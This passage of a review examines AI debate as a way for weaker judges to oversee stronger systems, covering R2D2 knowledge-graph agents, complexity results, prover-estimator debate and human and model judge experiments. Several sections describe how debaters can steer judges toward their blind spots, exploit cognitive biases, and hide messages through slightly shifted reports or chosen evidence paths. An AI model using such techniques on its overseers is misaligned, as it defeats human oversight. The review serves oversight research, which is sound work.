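On another of their measures, R2D2 found a connecting path for only 7.1% of the test triples, compared with 70.7% for MINERVA. The gap is mostly because the measure requires a path to reach the object, which R2D2's agents don't need to do. The path from Michael Jordan through the Chicago Bulls to the NBA would count as a failure, although it is good evidence that he is a basketball player. The 31.5 is therefore based on a small and possibly unusual share of R2D2's arguments.

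Newer systems still don't always show enough evidence to justify their verdicts. Ma and colleagues examined the evidence that SHARP displayed for 100 triples it had classified correctly. The evidence was relevant in 99 cases but sufficient to justify the verdict in only 85. In the other 15, SHARP was right for reasons it had not shown, or by luck. Ma and colleagues accept that displaying a chain of evidence doesn't guarantee that it caused the verdict, and they recommend SHARP for audits that a person supervises. The sample left out the triples that SHARP misclassified, where a supervisor would most need the evidence to be revealing.

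## When should debate before a limited judge favour the truth?

R2D2's results do not show whether the opposition between its agents improved the verdicts. Theorists have asked more generally under what rules the agent with the true answer wins when the judge could not have found that answer alone. That depends on whether the agents can reply to each other, how well they argue, and what kinds of mistakes the judge makes.

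### The game and its premise

Irving and colleagues defined a zero-sum game in which each agent chooses its own answer. Both may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Training is supposed to end in an equilibrium, where neither agent could do better by changing only its own strategy. If a lie is harder to defend than to refute, an agent that lies at equilibrium gives its opponent a winning reply, so both agents do best by telling the truth.

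This reasoning depends on the agents being able to reply to each other. In the holiday example, one agent argues against Bali because the passport won't arrive in time, but the other can answer that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped before that reply would have chosen differently. Irving and colleagues would therefore continue the debate until one agent has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single line of argument and leaves out the beaches and the weather. If both agents play well, they end up on the point that matters most, and who wins that point is evidence about everything they left out.

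Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can't evaluate a master's opening move but can count the score at the end of a game between two masters, and that score is evidence about the opening. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also treats two-player zero-sum games as debates about who should win, but notes that few problems come in that form.

### A claim that needs a reply

Suppose for now that a knowledge graph is complete, so that a missing edge means a false triple. The claim is that every film X directed has an actor who also worked with Y. X directed 32 films, each with a cast of 32. The debate has two moves:

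1. The opposing agent names a film.
2. The supporting agent names an actor.

The judge looks up three edges: that X directed the film, that the actor appeared in it, and that the actor worked with Y. If the first edge is missing, the opposing agent loses because it named a film that X didn't direct. If either of the others is missing, the supporting agent loses. If all three edges exist, the supporting agent wins.

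If the claim is true, the supporting agent can name a suitable actor for any film the opposing agent picks. If the claim is false, the opposing agent can pick a film that has no suitable actor. The agent arguing for the correct answer can therefore always win, and the judge needs only three lookups.

The same claim takes a lot of evidence to settle when only one agent argues. A supporting agent has to cite an actor for every film, which takes 96 edges, and the judge must also know that the list of films is complete. An opposing agent has to show that none of the 32 actors in its film worked with Y.

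A few citations from each side are not enough for the judge to tell whether the claim is true. Suppose 31 of the films have a suitable actor and one doesn't, so the claim is false. A supporting agent with three paths can cite three of the 31, just as it would if the claim were true. If the claim is true, the opposing agent can pick a film with only one suitable actor and point to three others in the cast. The judge can therefore receive the same evidence in both cases, and then no rule for weighing it will help.

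The order of the moves matters too. If the supporting agent went first, it would have to guess which film its opponent was about to name.

The example works only if the graph is complete. Otherwise, the supporting agent might name an actor who did work with Y and lose because nobody had recorded the collaboration. Under the open-world assumption, a failed lookup leaves the claim undecided.

### How far replies extend the judge's reach

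The film claim has the form "for every film there is an actor", which takes two moves. Claims with more such layers take more moves. Irving and colleagues used this to measure what debate could achieve in principle. They assume a judge whose working time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one agent supplies a solution for the judge to check, the class grows to NP, and each further turn adds another level. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debate can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

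One of their examples is counting the prime numbers below a huge number. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on. If the range contains all 2<sup>100</sup> numbers of up to 100 bits, 100 halvings lead to a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and test that number.

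The theorem assumes optimal play, so Bob has to know which half Alice miscounted. Finding out may take as much work as counting the primes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work more directly, as the number of bits the judge has to read. If the judge already has the cast lists, the film debate takes 11 bits: five to identify one of 32 films, five to identify one of 32 actors, and one to check whether that actor worked with Y. Without the agents, the judge might have to check all 1,024 places in the casts. No debate could reduce the 11 bits by much, because when an answer depends on all of n bits, the judge must read at least log₂ n of them, which is 10 here.

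For longer computations, they use cross-examination. One agent writes out the result of every step, the other points to a step that doesn't follow, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with s steps, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. They prove that essentially every problem in PSPACE has a debate in which the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. This reduces only the judge's work. An agent still has to write out the million steps, and the proof again assumes the agents have unlimited computing power.

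### The pixel experiment

The handwritten-digit experiment came fairly close to optimal play. Irving and colleagues trained the judge on random selections of lit pixels and then froze it. Instead of training the agents, they used a search program that tried 10,000 continuations against the actual judge before each move. In the main version, the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, and the honest agent had to beat all nine possible lies about an image. In a harder version, the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit.

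| Pixels shown | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar commits | Debate, liar doesn't commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The last column is the closer comparison with random pixels, because in both cases the judge chooses among all ten digits, whereas the judge compares only two when the liar commits. The gain from debate in that column is 11.5 or 15 percentage points, which is still large given that an adversary chose half of the pixels.

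The successful lies were mostly about two digits, as it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because the agents could reveal only lit pixels. If they could also have revealed dark ones, an honest agent could have refuted an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 has a stroke. Agents debating over a knowledge graph face the same restriction, since R2D2's opposing agent can't point to the absence of an edge that ought to be there.

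A follow-up, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, added a comparison with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one assigned answer. With a frozen judge, consultancy became less accurate as the adviser grew more capable, while debate stayed about as accurate. But debate was barely better than combining the same judge's verdicts on many random selections of pixels. When the judge was trained on the agents' own selections, debate and consultancy did about equally well. The follow-up suggests that the opponent helps mainly by keeping an agent from exploiting the judge, and that the mechanism in the complexity theorems contributed little to the results. R2D2 trains its judge on the agents' own paths and averages the scores of 50 debates, so it most resembles the conditions in which debate had no clear advantage.

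### True facts, selectively shown

The liar in the pixel experiment never showed a false pixel. Economists have studied the same problem in markets and courts, where interested parties can leave facts out but can't invent them.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found two ways a decision maker can still learn the truth. One is scepticism. If a buyer assumes a car's mileage is terrible when the seller doesn't disclose it, every seller with a better figure has a reason to reveal it. This works only if the buyer knows that the seller has the figure and what the seller would like the buyer to believe. The other is competition. If some informed party always stands to gain from the right decision, that party will supply the missing facts, and even a naive decision maker will decide correctly.

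R2D2's judge can't reason like the buyer in a particular debate, because it doesn't know which paths the agents passed over. Competition doesn't fully solve this problem, because it works only if the informed party can show everything that matters, and in the film example three paths are too few to do so.

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, studied a listener who has time for only two arguments. There are five facts, each of which favours one of two sides, and the side with more facts ought to win. Both debaters know all five facts but can cite only those in their own favour. There are 32 possible situations, and Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the listener's best rule in each type of debate:

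| Type of debate | Fewest wrong decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater cites two facts | 4 |
| Each debater cites one fact at the same time | 5 |
| One debater cites a fact, then the other replies | 3 |

With one speaker, the listener can divide the facts into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and accept the speaker's case only if both cited facts come from the same group. A speaker with three favourable facts always has such a pair. The rule fails in four situations, when the speaker has only two favourable facts and both are in the same group.

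When the opponent can reply, the listener can do better by letting the first fact raised determine which answers are valid. Under one of the best rules, only fact 2 can answer fact 1, and only fact 4 can answer fact 3. Each of the other facts has two valid answers. If a debater opens with fact 1 and fact 2 is also favourable, the opponent has no valid answer and the debater wins, so the listener learns about both facts after hearing only fact 1.

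If the debaters speak at the same time, they can't use such a rule properly, and the listener makes more mistakes than with one speaker. R2D2's agents take turns, but neither sees the other's paths, so their debate is closest to a simultaneous one. The model shows that hearing both sides isn't always better than hearing one, but it doesn't predict R2D2's accuracy, because it is very small and R2D2's agents cite three paths each.

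### Flaws that neither agent can find

In the film debate, an agent with access to the graph can find the bad film by searching. In harder problems, an agent may know that an argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) call this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrate it with prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

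Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. A dishonest agent says that x is prime, divides the numbers below x into ten intervals, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both agents can use a quick test to find out that x is not prime, so they know one of the ten claims must be false. But the honest agent can't identify the false claim without finding a factor, which no known method can do in a reasonable time for numbers this large. If the rules require the honest agent to pick the false claim, the dishonest agent will probably win.

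One solution is to make agents write out their whole argument in a form a person could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that the agent arguing for the correct answer then has the higher expected payoff, even if its computing power is limited. However, the arguments can become extremely long.

Prover-estimator debate keeps the short format but changes the second agent's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice must then pick a subclaim whose probability Bob got wrong and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and her reward depends on the size of Bob's error.

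With the ten intervals, Bob can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one. This lets him reject Alice's conclusion without finding the mistake. Alice can't find it either. Whichever subclaim she picks is probably true, so Bob's 90% confidence in it is off by only 0.1. If she uses the same trick in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01, and she earns almost nothing.

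The protocol also makes things harder for an honest Alice, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every subclaim. She can count on winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that if the answer to each subclaim changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some small ρ. In the paper's example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective. Overturning that majority requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4.

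The film claim is much less stable. If one of the 32 films, picked at random, turns out to have no suitable actor, the answer for each film has changed with probability only 1/32, but the conclusion is certainly false. That makes ρ equal to 32. The reward that the theorem guarantees to an honest Alice is 1/ρ² for an argument with one level of subclaims, which is 1/16 for the drug and about 1/1,000 for the films. The protocol is better suited to a claim about most of X's films than to one about all of them. (A revision in July 2026 changed the definition of stability to correct an error in the main theorem.)

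### Judges who make predictable mistakes

These results assume that the judge answers the last, small question correctly. Occasional random mistakes do limited damage, since the agents can debate the claim again. Predictable mistakes are more dangerous because the agents decide which small question the judge answers. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that the agents can steer a debate toward questions the judge is likely to get wrong.

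Suppose the judge in the film debate wrongly believes that one actor worked with Y. A random check of the 1,024 places in the casts would almost never reveal this single mistake. But if the actor appears in the one bad film, the supporting agent can name that actor and win every time. A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often a skilled agent can mislead it. Human judges seem vulnerable too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), most judges sided with the debater who exploited a bias.

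Voudouris suggests using a jury, which helps if the jurors make different mistakes. Three independent jurors who are each right 70% of the time reach the right majority verdict 78% of the time. But on a question where a common bias leaves each of them right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, so the jury does worse than a single juror would. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, observed a similar problem when copies of one language model shared a false belief and voting preserved the error. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, offers only a partial remedy, which changes the debate protocol instead.

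Averaging 50 R2D2 debates does not remove the judge's biases, because every debate shares them. Training can correct a bias that lowers the judge's accuracy on the training triples, but not one that lowers it only on claims unlike those triples.

### What else a correct verdict can carry

Even when the right side wins, the winning agent can often choose among several good arguments. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of an agent that must show that a bridge is unsafe. It can do so with evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, which is not what the debate is about. The judge then reaches the correct verdict but also forms a belief that nobody has examined.

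In their mathematical model, an agent reports a probability at every step of a long computation, and an opponent can object if a report is too far off. The agent shifts every report slightly up or down, depending on the hidden message. If the shift Δ is small enough, the agent's chance of winning hardly changes. But the information conveyed over T steps grows roughly with Δ²T, so a shift of 0.01 adds up to a clear signal after about 10,000 steps. Holland and colleagues propose also letting the opponent challenge the average error over many recent steps. Random errors mostly cancel out in an average, which makes a constant shift easier to detect. This stops the strategy they studied but not every way of sending a message.

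An agent choosing among 1,600 equally convincing paths in a knowledge graph could convey up to log₂ 1,600, or about 10.6, bits of information through its choice, without needing thousands of steps. For example, an agent defending the claim that someone is an actor could cite only the person's worst films. R2D2's rewards give its agents no reason to do this. But the agents choose paths only to persuade the judge about one triple, so a user who reads them can still get a lopsided picture of the person.

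### Does R2D2 meet the conditions?

| Condition | R2D2 |
|---|---|
| The agents have opposite interests | Partly: they argue opposite sides, but each earns only the score of its own paths |
| The agents can answer each other | No |
| The agents can't fabricate evidence | Yes, but a stored triple may be false |
| The judge can check the decisive point | No: it weighs the paths statistically |
| The agents play nearly optimally | Not measured |
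| The agents can find the flaws in an argument | Often, because the paths are short, but the flaw may not be in the graph |
| The judge makes few exploitable mistakes | Not measured, and the agents train on its scores |

The lack of a decisive check matters most. In the film debate, three lookups settle the claim. In an R2D2 debate, the query triple is missing from the graph, and the other triples usually only make it more or less likely to be true. Even if the agents could reply to each other forever, they might never reach an edge that decides whether Michael Jordan is a basketball player. The complexity theorems apply to claims whose truth follows from facts the judge can check, so R2D2's 75.1% accuracy is not evidence for or against them.

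Irving and colleagues want a debate to narrow to one disputed point, and they acknowledge that this may not work when the answer depends on many weak pieces of evidence. R2D2's judge instead adds up six separate arguments, which suits such questions better. But the agents lose the main advantage of narrowing, being able to defeat a long argument by exposing a single flaw.

Optimal play would be fairly easy to measure in R2D2. Buhl and colleagues list it among the assumptions of their safety argument, but they know of no reliable way to tell whether an advanced system has overlooked or avoided a better strategy. R2D2's agents have only about 1,600 two-step paths from a typical subject, so a researcher could have the judge score every path and compare the best with those the agents chose. A large gap would mean that the agents often lose for lack of skill, whichever side is right.

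Even where R2D2 resembles the original debate game, it has a further problem as a test of debate, because it trains the judge and the agents together. Irving and colleagues kept their judge fixed while the agents played, and they warn that joint training would be a particularly bad test. Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, and joint training requires the answers. Joint training is reasonable for a classifier, since a knowledge graph supplies plenty of labels, but it means R2D2 can't show whether debate would help a judge who has no labels to learn from.

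### What a path rebuttal would look like

Modest changes could close some of these gaps. In the debate about Richard Feynman's nationality, the opposing agent cited Feynman's Russian ethnicity and the fact that Russians live in Tajikistan. A rebuttal could start from a node in the opponent's path instead of from Feynman. The supporting agent would go from "Russian" to another person of Russian ethnicity, and then to that person's US nationality. This would show that the opponent's evidence is compatible with the claim, although it adds no information about Feynman.

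To find a path that rebuts the opponent's argument, an agent's network would have to take what the opponent has cited as input. The judge would also have to change, because at present it would treat the rebuttal as one more argument about Feynman. It would need to link the rebuttal to the path it answers, for example by processing the two together.

The rewards would have to change too, because a rebuttal may have no value on its own. One option is to base rewards on how much each turn changes the judge's output, measured before the final sigmoid. Suppose the output is 1.5 after the supporting agent's first path, 0.2 after the opposing agent's reply, and 1.1 after the rebuttal. The rebuttal would then add 0.9 to the supporting agent's reward and subtract 0.9 from its opponent's. If every change counts towards both agents' rewards in this way, the rewards always sum to zero, and each agent's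 total depends only on the judge's final output.

A single counterexample is still weak, since the opposing agent can answer with a person of Russian ethnicity who isn't American. The two could keep trading examples without showing which kind is more common. Irving and colleagues' method for counting primes would work better. The supporting agent could claim that 120 of the 200 people of Russian ethnicity in the graph are listed as US nationals, and give the count for each half of the list. The opposing agent would challenge the half whose count it believes is wrong, and after at most eight halvings the judge would look up one person.

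The judge would then have a reliable frequency after a handful of additions and a single lookup. But it would cover only the people in the graph. If the graph's contributors recorded famous Americans more thoroughly than anyone else, the count would exaggerate how often someone of Russian ethnicity is American, even if both agents agreed on it.

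## Do judges who know less decide better after a debate?

In several other experiments, the judge, like R2D2's, depends on evidence that two opposed sides select. Most use a short story in place of a graph. The debaters can read the whole story, but the judge sees little or none of it beyond the passages they quote. The questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading tests on stories of about 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. General knowledge is little help with an invented plot, so judges can rarely guess the answer. One debater defends the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one.

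In the later experiments, people and language models who could not read the story usually judged better after a debate. The benefit is much less reliable when the judge already has the relevant information.

### Quotations from an unseen story

The first attempts found no benefit. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three passages from the story. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with the story, far too little time to read it. They were more accurate when they saw both sides' passages than when they had the story alone, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

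Those arguments did not respond to each other, so the researchers added a round of counter-arguments in a second experiment. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports that people did about equally well with and without the arguments.

Passages without arguments most resemble R2D2's paths in these experiments, because two opposed writers chose them and nobody explained them. The passages helped, which is encouraging for R2D2. But the workers could click on a passage to see it in context, and R2D2's judge cannot.

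Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, did not let judges read the story at all and recruited better debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. Their software highlighted word-for-word quotations, so judges could tell the story's text from the debaters' claims about it. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser defended the right answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, although the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

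About two dozen verdicts were wrong in each condition. In 46% of the errors after debates, an honest debater failed to present important evidence. In 52% of the errors after consultancies, the judge could not extract the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. The first kind of error would become rarer if honest debaters were more skilful, but more skilful liars would make the second kind more common.

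Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. GPT-4 quoted less, repeated itself and lied unconvincingly. Consultancy did well only because judges were right 87% of the time even when a GPT-4 adviser argued for the wrong answer.

Stronger debaters restored the advantage a few months later. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one a model rated most persuasive. They also made a comparison with judges who read only the question and the two answers.

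| Experiment | Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The model judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as advisers became more persuasive. This is good evidence that an opponent limits the damage a persuasive liar can do. Debate still didn't help as much as access to the source, since a model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time.

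Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence. They point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

### How much depends on answering the other side

R2D2's agents never respond to each other, so it matters whether the benefit of debate comes from rebuttal or simply from hearing two sides. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated the two. They trained a small language model to win QuALITY debates and another copy to persuade the judge as a lone adviser. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts. They then compared four arrangements:

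| What the judge receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser, who defends the right answer half the time | 68% |
| An adviser for each answer, judged separately, with the two results averaged | 72% |
| An adviser for each answer, read side by side | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side can answer the other | 77% |

Judges were nine points more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a lone adviser. Seven of those points came from hearing both sides. At most two came from letting the debaters reply to each other, and those two may instead come from training, since the debaters had trained against an opponent and the advisers had not. Judges were as accurate after one-round debates, which allow no replies, as after two-round debates.

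R2D2 resembles the arrangement that scored 75%, because its judge considers both sides together. By analogy, this adds to the evidence that R2D2 lost little accuracy by leaving out rebuttals, and suggests that R2D2 would have done worse with only one agent.

But training against an opponent did change what the models learned. By the end, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had at the start. The advisers seemed to quote less, and by the end 98% of the quoted material in an adviser's second speech repeated its first. Arnesen and colleagues also tested the models on a judge that wasn't used in training. Debaters who did well with the original judge also did well with the new one, but the advisers' success carried over much less. The advisers had apparently learned what worked on one particular judge, and R2D2's rewards create similar incentives.

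Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points without requiring anyone to tell the debaters which answers were right. Training the advisers produced no such improvement.

### When the judge can see everything

The QuALITY results could mean that debate helps judges reason, or only that it gives them passages they lack. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using nine sets of questions. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

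When an article was hidden from the judges, all four except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better after a debate than alone, though reading the article helped more. When there was no hidden article, the benefit mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 gained a little, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was also the debaters' model, did worse after a debate than alone.

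Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but Kenton and colleagues consider that an easy comparison, because the adviser in consultancy has to defend a wrong answer half the time. Against the more demanding baseline of a judge who gets no help, most of debate's benefit in these experiments came from supplying missing evidence.

Debate can still help a judge who can see the whole problem. Elasky and colleagues tested a proposer and a critic on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, using five combinations of stronger debaters and weaker judges. They scored judges on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. In three combinations, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher when they heard the critic as well as the proposer. In the other two, adding the critic made no difference.

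The three successful combinations were the ones in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In all five combinations, the critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone was not enough for success.

The judge also has to check what the critic says. In the successful combinations, the judge usually worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict. In one of the other combinations, the judge did so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. That judge treated the critic's objection as testimony and summarized it. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both absent in each of the five combinations, so these cannot show which matters more.

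Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the successful combinations, they accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as before. A critic can show that a program is wrong by giving one input on which it fails, and the judge can work through that input. R2D2's judge has no such decisive check.

### Judges who start with an opinion

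Judges have no stake in questions about a story they haven't read, but they often already have a view on real claims, so Carro and colleagues asked for a verdict both before and after the debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, each giving three speeches of at most 100 words. There was no hidden source and no quotation check. About half of the human judges started with a correct general belief about the topic, and about half with a false one.

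Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028), which is still not far above guessing. With consultancy, accuracy stayed about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). This is reasonable evidence that people corrected themselves after reading a debate, but weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and with roughly a hundred people in each condition, the final nine-point gap could easily be due to chance.

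Two more groups, which read debates before discussing them, strengthen the case somewhat. One rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other from 50.5% to 54.3%. Both started near 50%, so a low starting point cannot explain their gains. Neither gain was statistically significant by itself, but both were in the same direction as the main result. The discussion added almost nothing.

The language models that served as judges already knew most of the answers:

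| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information and less when the judge has to revise a belief. That agrees with the results for hidden articles and explains why the better-informed models gained so little, but it doesn't explain why some models got worse. A judge that starts with the right answer can only become less accurate by changing it, and the debate exposes it to a capable debater arguing for the wrong one. The smallest model in the table ended up slightly less accurate than guessing.

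The researchers also instructed some models to hold a false belief, to see whether debate would correct it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy under this instruction rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These models had to play a role and also revise the assigned belief if the arguments were good enough, so their verdicts may partly reflect how they interpreted the instruction.

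### Persuasion without false facts

Verified quotations prevent fabrication, but debaters can still choose how to present the evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* measured how much presentation matters, using four detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to stick to the facts of the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a particular weakness in human judgement. Some versions put a favourable point first to influence how judges interpreted the rest (anchoring), while others were longer, used professional jargon or contained logical fallacies. They rewrote the true side and the false side equally often.

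Each of 369 participants judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Extra length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any single technique.

The researchers had selected these dialogues for persuasiveness. They showed each one to six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore don't measure how well an average attempt at manipulation would work. They may be a better guide to what a trained debater could do, since training also rewards arguments that sway the judge. However, such a debater could practise on the judge it had to persuade, whereas these dialogues were screened on models and then shown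 to people.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The true side always went first in two stories and always second in the other two, so this large gap could partly reflect which stories had the stronger opening case. Swapping the speakers within each story would have separated the effect of speaking order from differences between the stories.

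The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it less often than the others did (48% vs. 63% of the time). Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive. People who are better at solving mysteries may pay more attention to physical evidence, so telling everyone to focus on it might not help as much as this gap suggests.

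Length can affect model judges as well. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had small language models choose between a neutral explanation of a true answer and an emotional defence of a false one. They varied the word limit from 30 to 300. Most models made the fewest confident mistakes at 90 to 120 words, and some became easier to mislead as the answers grew longer. Only the false side could use persuasive language, so the experiment shows that these judges can be misled, but not how they would do if both sides argued on equal terms.

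### From quotations to graph paths

None of these experiments used paths from a knowledge graph, so applying their results to R2D2 is an inference. R2D2's format rules out some of the techniques that worked on judges. A path has two steps and no wording of its own, so an agent can't win by talking longer or by making a weak point sound technical. An agent also can't cite an edge that the graph lacks. This is stricter than a quotation check, since a debater can still misrepresent what a genuine quotation means.

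Agents have partial substitutes for these techniques. An agent can repeat a path, much as a human debater might make a longer speech. It can't state a fallacy, but it can choose facts that may lead the reader to one. For example, a reader shown the path from Richard Feynman's Russian ethnicity to Tajikistan might infer his nationality from where some other Russians live. In a biomedical graph, the names of genes and compounds may impress a lay reader as much as jargon would.

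The main danger is still that the judge won't see the right evidence. Many of the errors in the story debates happened because a dishonest adviser withheld the key passage or an honest debater overlooked it. Khan and colleagues reviewed the human judges' mistakes and found that the most common cause in debates was a weak case from the honest side, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. R2D2's agents can show an even smaller share of the evidence. Their six paths are less than 0.4% of the roughly 1,600 that start at a typical subject, whereas the human debaters revealed 3.5% of a story. This comparison is rough because most paths are irrelevant, although most of a story is irrelevant too.

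The same restrictions also take away tools an honest debater needs. When the opposing agent cites Michael Jordan's time with the Chicago White Sox, a debater who could write would answer that he played baseball only briefly. R2D2's supporting agent could convey this only if the graph stored the dates and a path could reach them. Michael and colleagues also suggest that judges trust a claim more when an opponent had the chance to refute it and didn't. In R2D2, the judge can't learn anything about a path from an agent's failure to answer it, because the agent never saw the path.

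The order of the paths can't influence R2D2's judge, but it could influence a person who forms a view from the first path they read. Hildebrandt and colleagues sensibly shuffled the paths in their survey. If each reader gets a different order, the effect largely averages out over a group, though each reader may still be swayed.

How much the judge already knows probably matters most. R2D2 hides the subject, which puts its judge in nearly the same position as someone who has never read the story, and debate has its best record with judges like that. A survey respondent who recognized Macaulay Culkin from *Home Alone*, or a language model trained on thousands of pages about Michael Jordan, is more like the six models that knew most of the answers before the debate began, of which only one clearly improved.

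## What changes when language models argue over a knowledge graph?

An R2D2 agent can only point to edges. A language model can also explain why an edge matters, answer the other side and bring in evidence from outside the graph. But using language models removes two safeguards: a debater can cite an edge that the graph doesn't contain, and the judge may have learned in training whether the claim is true.

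The word "debate" also covers more methods among language models. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies of debate between language models and found no widely accepted definition. Their own definition requires agents that discuss the same task and can put forward opposing arguments over several rounds, but the agents don't have to be assigned opposite sides. R2D2 wouldn't meet this definition, because its agents never see each other's paths. Such debates usually end with a vote among the agents, with no separate judge. Systems that use debate to check facts or answer questions from a graph differ mainly in whether the agents have assigned sides, what counts as evidence, and what the judge sees.

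### Four agents around one triple

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Diverse Perspectives*, built MAKGED to find false triples in a knowledge graph, which is R2D2's task under another name. Its four agents are versions of the language model Llama2, and each has different evidence:

- the edges that leave the subject
- the edges that arrive at the subject
- the edges that leave the object
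- the edges that arrive at the object

For (Michael Jordan, has profession, basketball player), one agent would get Jordan's teams and films, and another would get the other people the graph lists as basketball players. A second neural network condenses each set of edges into 64 numbers, which Llama2 receives with the text of the triple. Li and colleagues trained the agents on labelled triples to give the right verdict, and no agent has a side to defend or is rewarded for persuading anyone.

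The agents first judge the triple independently. If all four agree, their verdict is final. Otherwise they exchange reasons and revise their verdicts for up to three rounds, and the majority decides. If they are still split two against two, another model, the summarizer, reads the whole discussion and decides. On average the agents agreed after 1.8 rounds, and about 12% of cases ended in a tie.

Li and colleagues tested the system on WN18RR and on FB15K, a sample of Freebase, and then took parts of it away:

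| Version | FB15K | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 77.5% | 82.8% |
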